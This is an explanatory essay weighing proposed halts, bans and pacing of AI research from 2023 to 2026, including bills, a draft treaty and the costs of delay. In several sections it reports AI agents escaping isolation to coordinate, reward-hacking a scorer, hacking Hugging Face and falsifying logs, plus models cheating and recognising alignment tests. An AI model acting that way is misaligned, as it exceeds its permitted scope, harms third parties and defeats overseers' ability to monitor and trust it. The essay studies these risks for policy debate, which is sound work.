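# Halting AI Research: The Case For and Against, and Whether AI Researchers Can Judge It

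## What a halt to AI research would stop, and who has asked for one

A halt to AI research would stop work that makes AI systems more capable than a set level. It can be a ban, which has no planned end, or a moratorium, which ends on a set date or when stated conditions are met. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, legislators and some employees of AI companies have asked for halts ranging from a six-month break in training the largest models to a permanent ban on machines far more intelligent than people. They usually argue that developers are making AI systems more capable faster than they are learning to make those systems do what people intend. Some people ask only for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the work without stopping it.

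### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable built so far. Its core is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, the developer gives the network an enormous amount of text and other data and has it repeatedly predict the next fragment. After each batch, an algorithm measures the error in the predictions and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This stage takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is a poor assistant.

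A second stage, post-training, shapes how the model behaves. People or other models grade its answers, and further training makes high-graded answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers instead. During post-training, the model learns to follow instructions, refuse some requests and keep working on long tasks. Developers now seek more of their progress from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific review of AI.

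The resulting behaviour emerges from training, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues stress in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and nobody writes it line by line. It is stored in hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, which no engineer can edit by hand to install a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, but few developers would dispute this description.

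### Capabilities and alignment

Capabilities are what an AI system is able to do, regardless of how people use it or what it is inclined to do. A system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, and "alignment" also refers to the research that aims at this. A system can be very capable but badly aligned. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test at OpenAI, as Aguirre (2026) recalled in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. More than 1,000 agents had found their own way onto the internet and worked together to get around OpenAI's restrictions, according to Bernie Sanders's Senate office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The agents needed strong capabilities to break in, and it was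 a failure of alignment that they did so against OpenAI's restrictions.

The two kinds of work are harder to separate in the laboratory. Training models on human ratings was developed largely as alignment research, but it also turned raw text predictors into products people would pay for. Some alignment failures appear only in sufficiently capable models, so researchers who study them want the newest models. Others hope to have AI take over alignment research entirely. That was the aim of OpenAI's Superalignment team, since disbanded, and Scher and colleagues describe it as a key focus of a team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

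A model that could do alignment research well could presumably do capabilities research too. This might lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Part of this loop already exists. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, as Del Schlangen noted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

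Anyone who wants to stop capabilities research and spare alignment research therefore has to draw a line through work that serves both.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 bill

The first call for a halt to reach a wide public was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols that outsiders could audit.

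In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute conceded that the new regulators and tracking systems it also wanted would take longer than the six-month pause, but hoped that the pause would help build the political will for them. It proposed measuring a model's power by the total computation used to train it, and noted that very few companies could train a model large enough to fall under the pause.

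The letter drew 31,810 signatures, though early on pranksters added the names of people who had not signed. No leading lab announced a pause, and more powerful models followed. Some critics thought the request was far too small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who has long written about AI risk, wanted an international treaty to end the development of powerful AI, with air strikes on rogue data centers as a last resort. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, was also worried, but he doubted that a halt was practical while companies and countries were competing, and he thought development should continue. Silk (2023), in *Should AI Development Be Stopped?*, reported both positions and complained that the warnings were too vague for the public to judge.

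Two and a half years later Hinton signed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the one-sentence statement, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until a broad consensus exists among scientists that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The early signatories included Yoshua Bengio, the most cited AI scientist, as well as a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Prince Harry and the former White House adviser Steve Bannon. More than 134,000 people have now signed.

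Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed both texts, said the 2025 statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In practice it would work as a moratorium that ends when certain conditions are met rather than on a set date. Those conditions are loose, because the signatories did not specify who decides when a consensus exists or which scientists count towards it.

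In September 2026 the idea reached the US Congress as a bill. Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal department had rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

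The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, define superintelligence much more broadly than the 2025 signatories did. The preamble to the 2025 statement, which thezvi quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, concerns systems that could significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or could easily be modified to do so, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also outlaw systems with any one of six "precursor" traits. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to deceive humans, to modify a system's own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction.

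Schlangen's objection in Reason concerns another trait on the list, the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When the sponsors announced the bill, they described today's models as able to automate research, so by their own account the ban would cover systems that already exist. Schlangen is a hostile critic, but the argument rests on the bill's text and the sponsors' words, and it is hard to see how to answer it without changing the text. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has pressed for AI regulation since 2023, rejects a permanent, unilateral ban in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), but accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, might be necessary.

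The bill has not become law. It was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight, the Associated Press reported in *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (ABC News, 2026). The midterm elections in November improved its prospects somewhat. Sanders plans to try again in January 2027 with a Senate majority behind him, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

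Calls for a slower pace also came from inside the companies in 2026. In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would favour a pause if other companies and countries joined, as Hunt recounts in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. Employees published a joint statement in July, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discussed the question in essays.

### The range of proposals

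Other proposals fall within this range. The most detailed is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would begin with the United States and China and extend to as many other countries as possible. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would ban new training at a scale developers have already reached, though people could keep using existing models.

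A limit on computation alone does not stop AI from becoming more capable, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for four years, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model that would take 81 (3⁴) times as much computation today. They therefore propose restricting research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs, though they call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

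Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, wants a narrower ban. His planned Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models that recursively self-improve, or change their own core objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, described the plan from a summary Khanna gave CNBC.

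Pacing is the mildest and least defined request. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI in September 2026 but did not specify a speed. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the call and said governments should also halt the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement.

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Who is bound | What ends it |
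|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 (Future of Life Institute) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All AI labs; in practice a handful | The date |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 (Hardin) | Development of superintelligence | Open | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Possibly decades | The US, China and every state they can bring in | A years-long record of success in alignment, and controls on misuse, among other conditions |
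| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 (Sanders and Casar) | Superintelligence; advanced AI development | Permanently; temporarily | Any person or company under US law | Nothing for the ban; new federal rules for the pause |
| Human Control Over AI Act, planned (Stan) | Models that improve themselves | Open | US developers | Federal safeguards and an agency's approval |
| "Responsible pacing", September 2026 (Aguirre) | Nothing outright | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

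Almost no one proposes to stop all AI research. The organisers of the 2023 letter explicitly ruled that out. Scher and colleagues would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars, and Casar told reporters that his bill would not pause all AI. People still often misread the proposals. On the day of the first announcement, a widely read post on X claimed that all AI development in the United States would stop. An indirect measure might reach further than any of these proposals. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill drafted by Bernie Sanders's Senate office in March 2026, would freeze the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Data centers serve ordinary users as well as training runs, so the freeze would constrain every kind of AI.

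These proposals raise two questions. The first is whether a halt is the rational way to get advanced AI that does what people intend, given its drawbacks and how rivals would behave. The second is whose judgement should count in deciding. The 2025 signatories would keep their prohibition in force until scientists broadly agree that it is safe to lift, and Sanders and Casar would give their new department an advisory board of AI experts. Both plans give a role to experts, many of whom build these systems for a living.

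## The argument that a halt is the rational way to alignment

People who want a halt for the sake of alignment mostly give the same reasons, though they disagree about how likely disaster is. At one extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute, quote this claim at the start of their draft treaty but argue from the weaker premise that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, writes that there is "no technical solution in sight" for keeping people in control of AI vastly smarter than they are.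 In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, written in September 2026 after the Hugging Face attack, he urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

Their shared argument has five premises:

1. Present methods do not secure alignment in systems much more capable than today's.
2. A failure of alignment in such a system could be irreversible.
3. At the present pace, capabilities are outrunning alignment research.
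4. Researchers would use the time gained by a halt to close the gap.
5. No cheaper course would close it.

Suppose the chance of an irreversible failure is *p* if development continues as it is and *q* if it resumes after a halt. Let *L* be the loss from such a failure and *C* the loss from halting. The halt is then worthwhile if (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *C*. If a halt lowered the chance of failure from 10% to 9%, it would be worthwhile as long as the loss from halting was less than a hundredth of the loss from failure.

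Premise 2 makes *L* enormous, and premises 1 and 3 are reasons to think *p* is not small. But if a halt postpones a disaster without making it less likely, *q* equals *p* and the delay is the only benefit. Advocates of a halt usually focus mostly on the size of the danger. Whether a halt would reduce that danger depends on premise 4.

### Whether present methods would hold

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from a model's weights why it made a particular choice or how it would act in a situation unlike its training. Miotti reports Amodei as saying that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. Scher and colleagues add that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still trick frontier models into producing what their developers forbid. The models sometimes lie to users, and they "reward hack", which means earning a high score in a way the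 developers did not intend.

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was reward hacking on a large scale. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying it. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and many of them had tasks they could not complete by the permitted route. They looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

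This is good evidence for the first premise for two reasons. First, better instructions would probably not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's instructions clearly stated which route was allowed, and the agents recognised in their own reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but over 90% of those active on their message board while it was gathering pace joined it. Second, although most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, though some of its safeguards were switched off for the test.

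Other details are more reassuring. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and the investigators reported no larger aim. When agents reasoned about falsifying the records of their actions, the intended target was the scorer rather than people, at least in the cases the investigators saw. The investigators could also read the agents' reasoning afterwards, and saw little sign that the agents were trying to hide it. However, the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Without those answers, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company needs a modest repair or a different method.

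Other evidence suggests that alignment is going tolerably well in current models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's summary of the findings, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), none of the companies had found clear evidence of long-term power-seeking in these agents, but at least 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

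Reassuring results from alignment tests are also becoming harder to interpret, because a model that can recognize such a test may behave well only during it. In a November 2026 study for METR, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looked fake.

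The most substantial objection to the first premise comes from Amodei (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, and so is not fixed like the odds in a roll of the dice. He writes of the risks that, with the right choices, "we can make them very small". He may be right, but he is predicting what developers will learn to do, whereas the premise concerns the methods they have now. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, is more guarded. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gives "our uncertainties about alignment" as the reason to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build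 AI safely. So he and the advocates of a halt disagree more about whether the premise is true than about what to do if it is.

Another objection is that superintelligence is science fiction. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, is subtitled "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." A ban meant to prevent something has to come before it, so this is a weak argument against a ban. It is a stronger argument about timing, because if such systems are many decades away, halting now would give up a great deal and protect people from very little.

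The 2026 evidence supports the premise as worded, but it is far from establishing Yudkowsky and Soares's much stronger claim, because failures in today's systems cannot show that building more capable ones would lead to extinction.

### Whether people could recover from a failure

Scher and colleagues accept that humanity would probably survive most of the disasters AI might cause, including wars, engineered diseases and economic collapse. They make an exception for an AI system capable of permanently disempowering people. Such a system might then kill them on purpose, perhaps to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Hunt quotes a similar warning from the UK's AI Security Institute, which in December 2025 described a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control".

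No AI system has come close to this. During the July attack, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later. According to URIBurner's summary of the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR's study of the four companies found that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission, but could not have kept them running against a determined effort to shut them down.

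That margin of safety comes from the agents' limited capabilities, and capabilities are rising. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet by infecting its computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People could recover from such a disaster, but he expects the possible damage to keep growing.

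People can learn from AI's failures only if they notice the small ones and survive all of them. Many engineers would object to a halt on the grounds that technology becomes safe through failure, as it did when builders learned from exploding boilers and falling bridges. They would expect AI to produce small disasters before any large one, and people to respond to them. The July attack is an example, since it was one of the two things that persuaded Amodei to call for pacing. But the agents in July were already experimenting with altering the records of what they did. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries, and the investigators could not rule out that they had missed others. A more capable system might give no detectable warning.

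The premise is only that a failure *could* be irreversible, which is hard to deny. The disagreement is over how probable such a failure is. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than a 10% risk and would kill millions of times fewer people. This comparison is fair if the 10% figure is, but that figure is a rough summary of expert opinion. Nobody can rely on it while also holding that AI experts are poor judges of the danger, unless they can explain why the experts would err towards alarm.

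### The speed of capabilities and of alignment research

Several measurements show that AI capabilities are advancing faster than before. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a wide margin of error of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check the estimate closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

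A more dramatic figure comes from the "pretraining loss" of OpenAI's models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. On OpenAI's scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

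This may be a single jump rather than a new trend. According to *gw's Shortform* (2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of accumulated research at once. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported that two broader indexes of capability show no matching break. METR hypothesizes that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. The sevenfold figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast models are becoming more capable overall. The doubling at Anthropic is the better figure to argue from, because a catch-up at OpenAI would not explain it.

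Figures for researchers' productivity are even less reliable. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. In a July note, METR (2026) cited self-reported improvements of about two and four times, and advised caution about both.

The third premise compares two speeds, and people have measured only one of them. There is no agreed way to measure progress in alignment research, and the evidence about its speed is indirect. It comes from tests of which kinds of work AI does well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update to its tests of how well models do the tasks involved in AI research. The models kept improving quickly where a computer can check the answer,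 as in programming, but did much worse where the work takes judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This matters because designing evaluations is a central part of alignment research. If AI speeds up checkable work more than work that needs judgement, it will probably speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, widening the gap between them. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because capabilities researchers also need judgement, for example in choosing a new direction, and much of alignment research is ordinary programming.

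The investigation of the July attack shows both how AI can help and where it falls short. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computation to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They could not have done this by hand in six days. But the AI analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. They also ran on one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the analysts lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if the analysts had lied.

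Moving money, staff and chips to alignment would surely help, but it may not close the gap, because some of the work has to happen in order. Researchers cannot test a remedy until they know the cause, and meanwhile the company has trained a new model. The leading companies no longer seem to think spending alone is enough. Kaplan describes a proposal by Pachocki that each company set limits on capabilities and cross them only after its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a particular milestone. Companies would not need such limits if alignment research were keeping up.

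### What researchers would do with the time

Amodei opposed a pause in 2023, asking "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He wrote in September 2026 that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks the situation is completely different now because current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In his view, an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

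He has a point about the July attack, because nobody could have observed its most striking feature, the agents' collective behavior, in GPT-4. Agents divided up the work and sacrificed their own chances of success to get information for the group. Together they did things that the investigators believe no single agent of similar ability could have done, however long it ran.

But researchers in 2023 did have things to work on. GPT-4's weights were as unreadable as those of its successors, so anyone trying to understand the inside of a neural network had plenty to study. Theoretical work on what a well-aligned system would be, or on how to correct a system that may resist correction, needs no new model. Reward hacking was also a known problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Amodei co-wrote, listed it among the problems to solve, and ten years later it was at the root of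 the most serious incident so far. The comparison with bacteria is also a weaker objection than it sounds, because much of what biologists know about human genes began with experiments on bacteria. None of this proves that a pause in 2023 would have helped, and no leading lab tried one.

This disagreement is part of a larger one over whether alignment research always needs more capable models. If it does, and researchers can understand each level of capability only after someone has built it, then no one will understand the first system that could escape human control until it exists. Taken strictly, this view is a reason never to build such a system, so it is a strange argument against a halt.

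Scher and colleagues, who advocate a halt, expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so advanced that people could not recover from a mistake. If so, researchers could study today's models for twenty years without encountering those problems. They would need a theory that predicts how a far more capable system will behave, and nobody knows how to produce one or how long it would take. This seems to me the weakest point in the case for a very long halt.

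A shorter halt is easier to defend because researchers already have specific work to do during it. Under a halt at today's level, they could keep using existing models and studying their internals. They could trace a failure back to its cause, which nobody outside OpenAI has done for the July attack. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to find out which training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would address the cause, and it accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Researchers could also design tests that models do not recognise as tests. At present, a developer may replace a model before anyone has finished studying it, whereas the models would stay the same during a halt.

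How much more alignment work researchers could do depends on how the halt defines its limit. Under the draft treaty, they could still train modest models for experiments. But they could not retrain a frontier model from scratch with different rewards to check whether they had found the cause of a failure, because the run would exceed the treaty's limit on computation. A halt that capped capability instead would allow this experiment but would be harder to enforce, since nobody can be certain how capable a model will be before training it.

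Time alone would not give researchers access to models. The investigators of the July attack could not run the research model behind most of it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not run it either.

Another doubt is that companies might use a halt to cut costs or prepare for its end rather than work on alignment. Their incentive to do that work would depend on the terms of the halt. A pause with a fixed end date, like the six months in the 2023 open letter, ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. If a moratorium ends only when developers can show progress on alignment, they have a strong commercial reason to make that progress.

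### Cheaper courses

The fifth premise is the hardest to establish, because it rules out every alternative, including ones that nobody has tried. Its defenders can show that some current alternatives are weak.

One alternative to a halt is to let companies assess their own risks. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. Anthropic may still have been right, but a company's assurance is a poor substitute for a halt if it does not convince outside reviewers.

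Another approach is to have AI do the alignment research. This would be cheap and fast if it worked, but the models are weakest at the parts that need judgement, and people would have to trust systems whose trustworthiness is in question. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help.

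Pacing is the most serious alternative, and Amodei prefers it to a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". If a year or two of extra work would be enough, pacing could provide that time while people kept benefiting from better AI. The measures offered so far would provide much less. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Lifland's group estimates that even if every developer waited 60 to 90 days, the full automation of AI research would arrive only about two months later. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop.

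The metaphor assumes that the driver cannot see any better at low speed. Slower AI development does give people more time to study the risks, so a much stricter form of pacing might work. The AI Futures Project has recommended a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence slowly and in the open, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This would give up fewer of AI's benefits than a halt, but it would also need an international agreement, so it would not be much easier to arrange. The evidence shows that the easy measures now in place are too weak, but not whether a strict slowdown would work as well as a halt.

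### A short moratorium or a long one

The five premises do not determine how long a halt should last. A halt of a year or two requires different versions of the premises than a halt of several decades.

| Premise | What a short moratorium needs | What a long moratorium needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Present methods | They have serious faults that researchers might repair | They cannot be repaired, and alignment needs a new approach |
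| 2. Irreversibility | Failures are becoming costly | A failure could be permanent |
| 3. Relative speed | Capabilities are ahead for now | The gap will persist after any brief pause |
| 4. Use of the time | Current models would repay a year or two of study | Theory will advance without more capable models to test it on |
| 5. Cheaper courses | Present pacing measures are too weak | Even a strict slowdown would fail |

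The evidence from 2026 fits the argument for a short halt well. Amodei himself supplies much of the support. If current models are a gold mine, researchers have less need of new ones, and he estimates the useful delay at a year or two. The argument for a halt of decades depends on claims that nobody has been able to test, especially that theory would advance far enough. Its advocates can reply that a short halt may end with the hardest problems unsolved, and that restarting on schedule would then be reckless.

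Miotti adds a reason to start a halt early, however long it lasts. Governments can monitor AI development today because it takes scarce chips and enormous data centers. He expects better algorithms and hardware to make monitoring impossible, perhaps within a few years. If he is right, governments that wait for conclusive evidence on the first three premises may no longer be able to enforce a halt.

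Lifland's proposal leaves the length of the pause open. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume as slowly as competition allows if China proved determined to race. A moratorium that ends on stated conditions would also leave the length open. It could be short if researchers found that present methods can be repaired, and it would continue if they found otherwise.

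## What a halt would cost

A halt is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk enough to make up for what people lose. Some people might die of diseases that better AI would have cured. Progress might jump dangerously when the halt ended, or the halt might never end. Governments would also need new powers to enforce the halt.

### Lives and income forgone

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) bases its case against a long delay on the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur every day. The paper shocked some readers because Bostrom's earlier work in philosophy had helped make extinction from AI a serious subject. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation still faces a small risk of dying from the disease each day, and that risk adds up. If aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, people would die during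 a halt who could otherwise have been saved. Bostrom adds that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and that the old and the sick are the least able to wait.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, lists faster economic growth among the benefits at stake and writes that slowing AI is not a decision to take lightly.

A halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep the AI they already have. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a temporary pause in which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers. Existing models might then become cheaper and easier to get for a while.

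In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates what customers would lose. He models the period in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outdoing top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In one plan, the lab does only safety research for 7.5 months, then resumes development with much more of its computing power on safety. Customers lose about half the value of the lab's services over two years, but only 4.1% over five years, because the services that arrive later are so much more valuable. Under a more cautious plan, they lose 13% over five years and get no services for the first two. Gan bases the scenario on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, and he does not count lives.

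Bostrom himself doubts that AI short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach patients. A one-year halt today would therefore probably lead to few extra deaths next year. Its main harm would come later, if it delayed by a year the arrival of systems that could reverse ageing.

Specialised medical AI, which most proposals would still allow, could make a halt less harmful. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people now alive could expect to survive the wait. Nobody knows whether specialised systems could achieve anything like that reduction.

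Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, replied more generally to Semafor that "if you want to actually benefit from that growth and abundance", you have to avoid the risks. He is right that a cure is worth little to patients if the AI system that found it later kills them. But this is a reason to wait only if waiting makes AI safer.

### The jump when a halt ends

A ban on training large models would not stop factories from making chips or researchers from having ideas. When the ban ended, developers could use all the chips and ideas that had built up, and capabilities might rise in months by as much as they would otherwise have risen in years. AI researchers call this build-up an overhang. Bostrom warns that such a leap could be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems first.

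Even during a strict pause, companies could prepare to resume development. The AI Futures Project expects that they might stockpile training data and that their staff would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that developers confident that a halt would end on a fixed date could spend the time until then preparing for a surge.

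In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, and the speed of research rises with the square root of computing power. A lab that pauses for a year at the start therefore resumes at twice the research speed. By his equations, it then needs about 11 months to cover what would have taken 18 without the pause, so the pause delays the final level by only about five months.

Gan finds that this rush could make a catastrophe less likely. Even if safety research achieved nothing during the pause, the chance of catastrophe would fall by 4.7 percentage points, because the lab waits while its models are still fairly harmless, then moves quickly through the levels at which running them is dangerous. If the pause begins after about the thirteenth month, the risk rises instead, because the lab spends the year-long pause running a dangerous model.

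This result assumes that a step up in capability is equally dangerous however fast the lab takes it. People who worry about an overhang think faster steps are more dangerous, and Gan acknowledges that the result could reverse if they are right. His model also stops counting danger once the lab reaches the final level, which favors finishing quickly. So an overhang need not be harmful, but the model leaves out the harm people most fear from it.

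Governments could limit the build-up by restricting chip production and research on algorithms as well as training, but this would require them to control much more of the economy and of science.

### A temporary halt that never ends

Some moratoriums on technology have been brief. In 1974, biologists suspended certain experiments on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms), but they resumed them within a few years. In 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments that could make some viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in 2017.

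Other moratoriums turned into lasting bans. The nuclear powers suspended their tests in 1958. The suspension broke down in 1961, but a 1963 treaty banned tests above ground, and that ban is still in force. Moratoriums on human cloning and on editing genes that children would inherit show no sign of ending. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a complete phase-out. It closed its last reactors in 2023.

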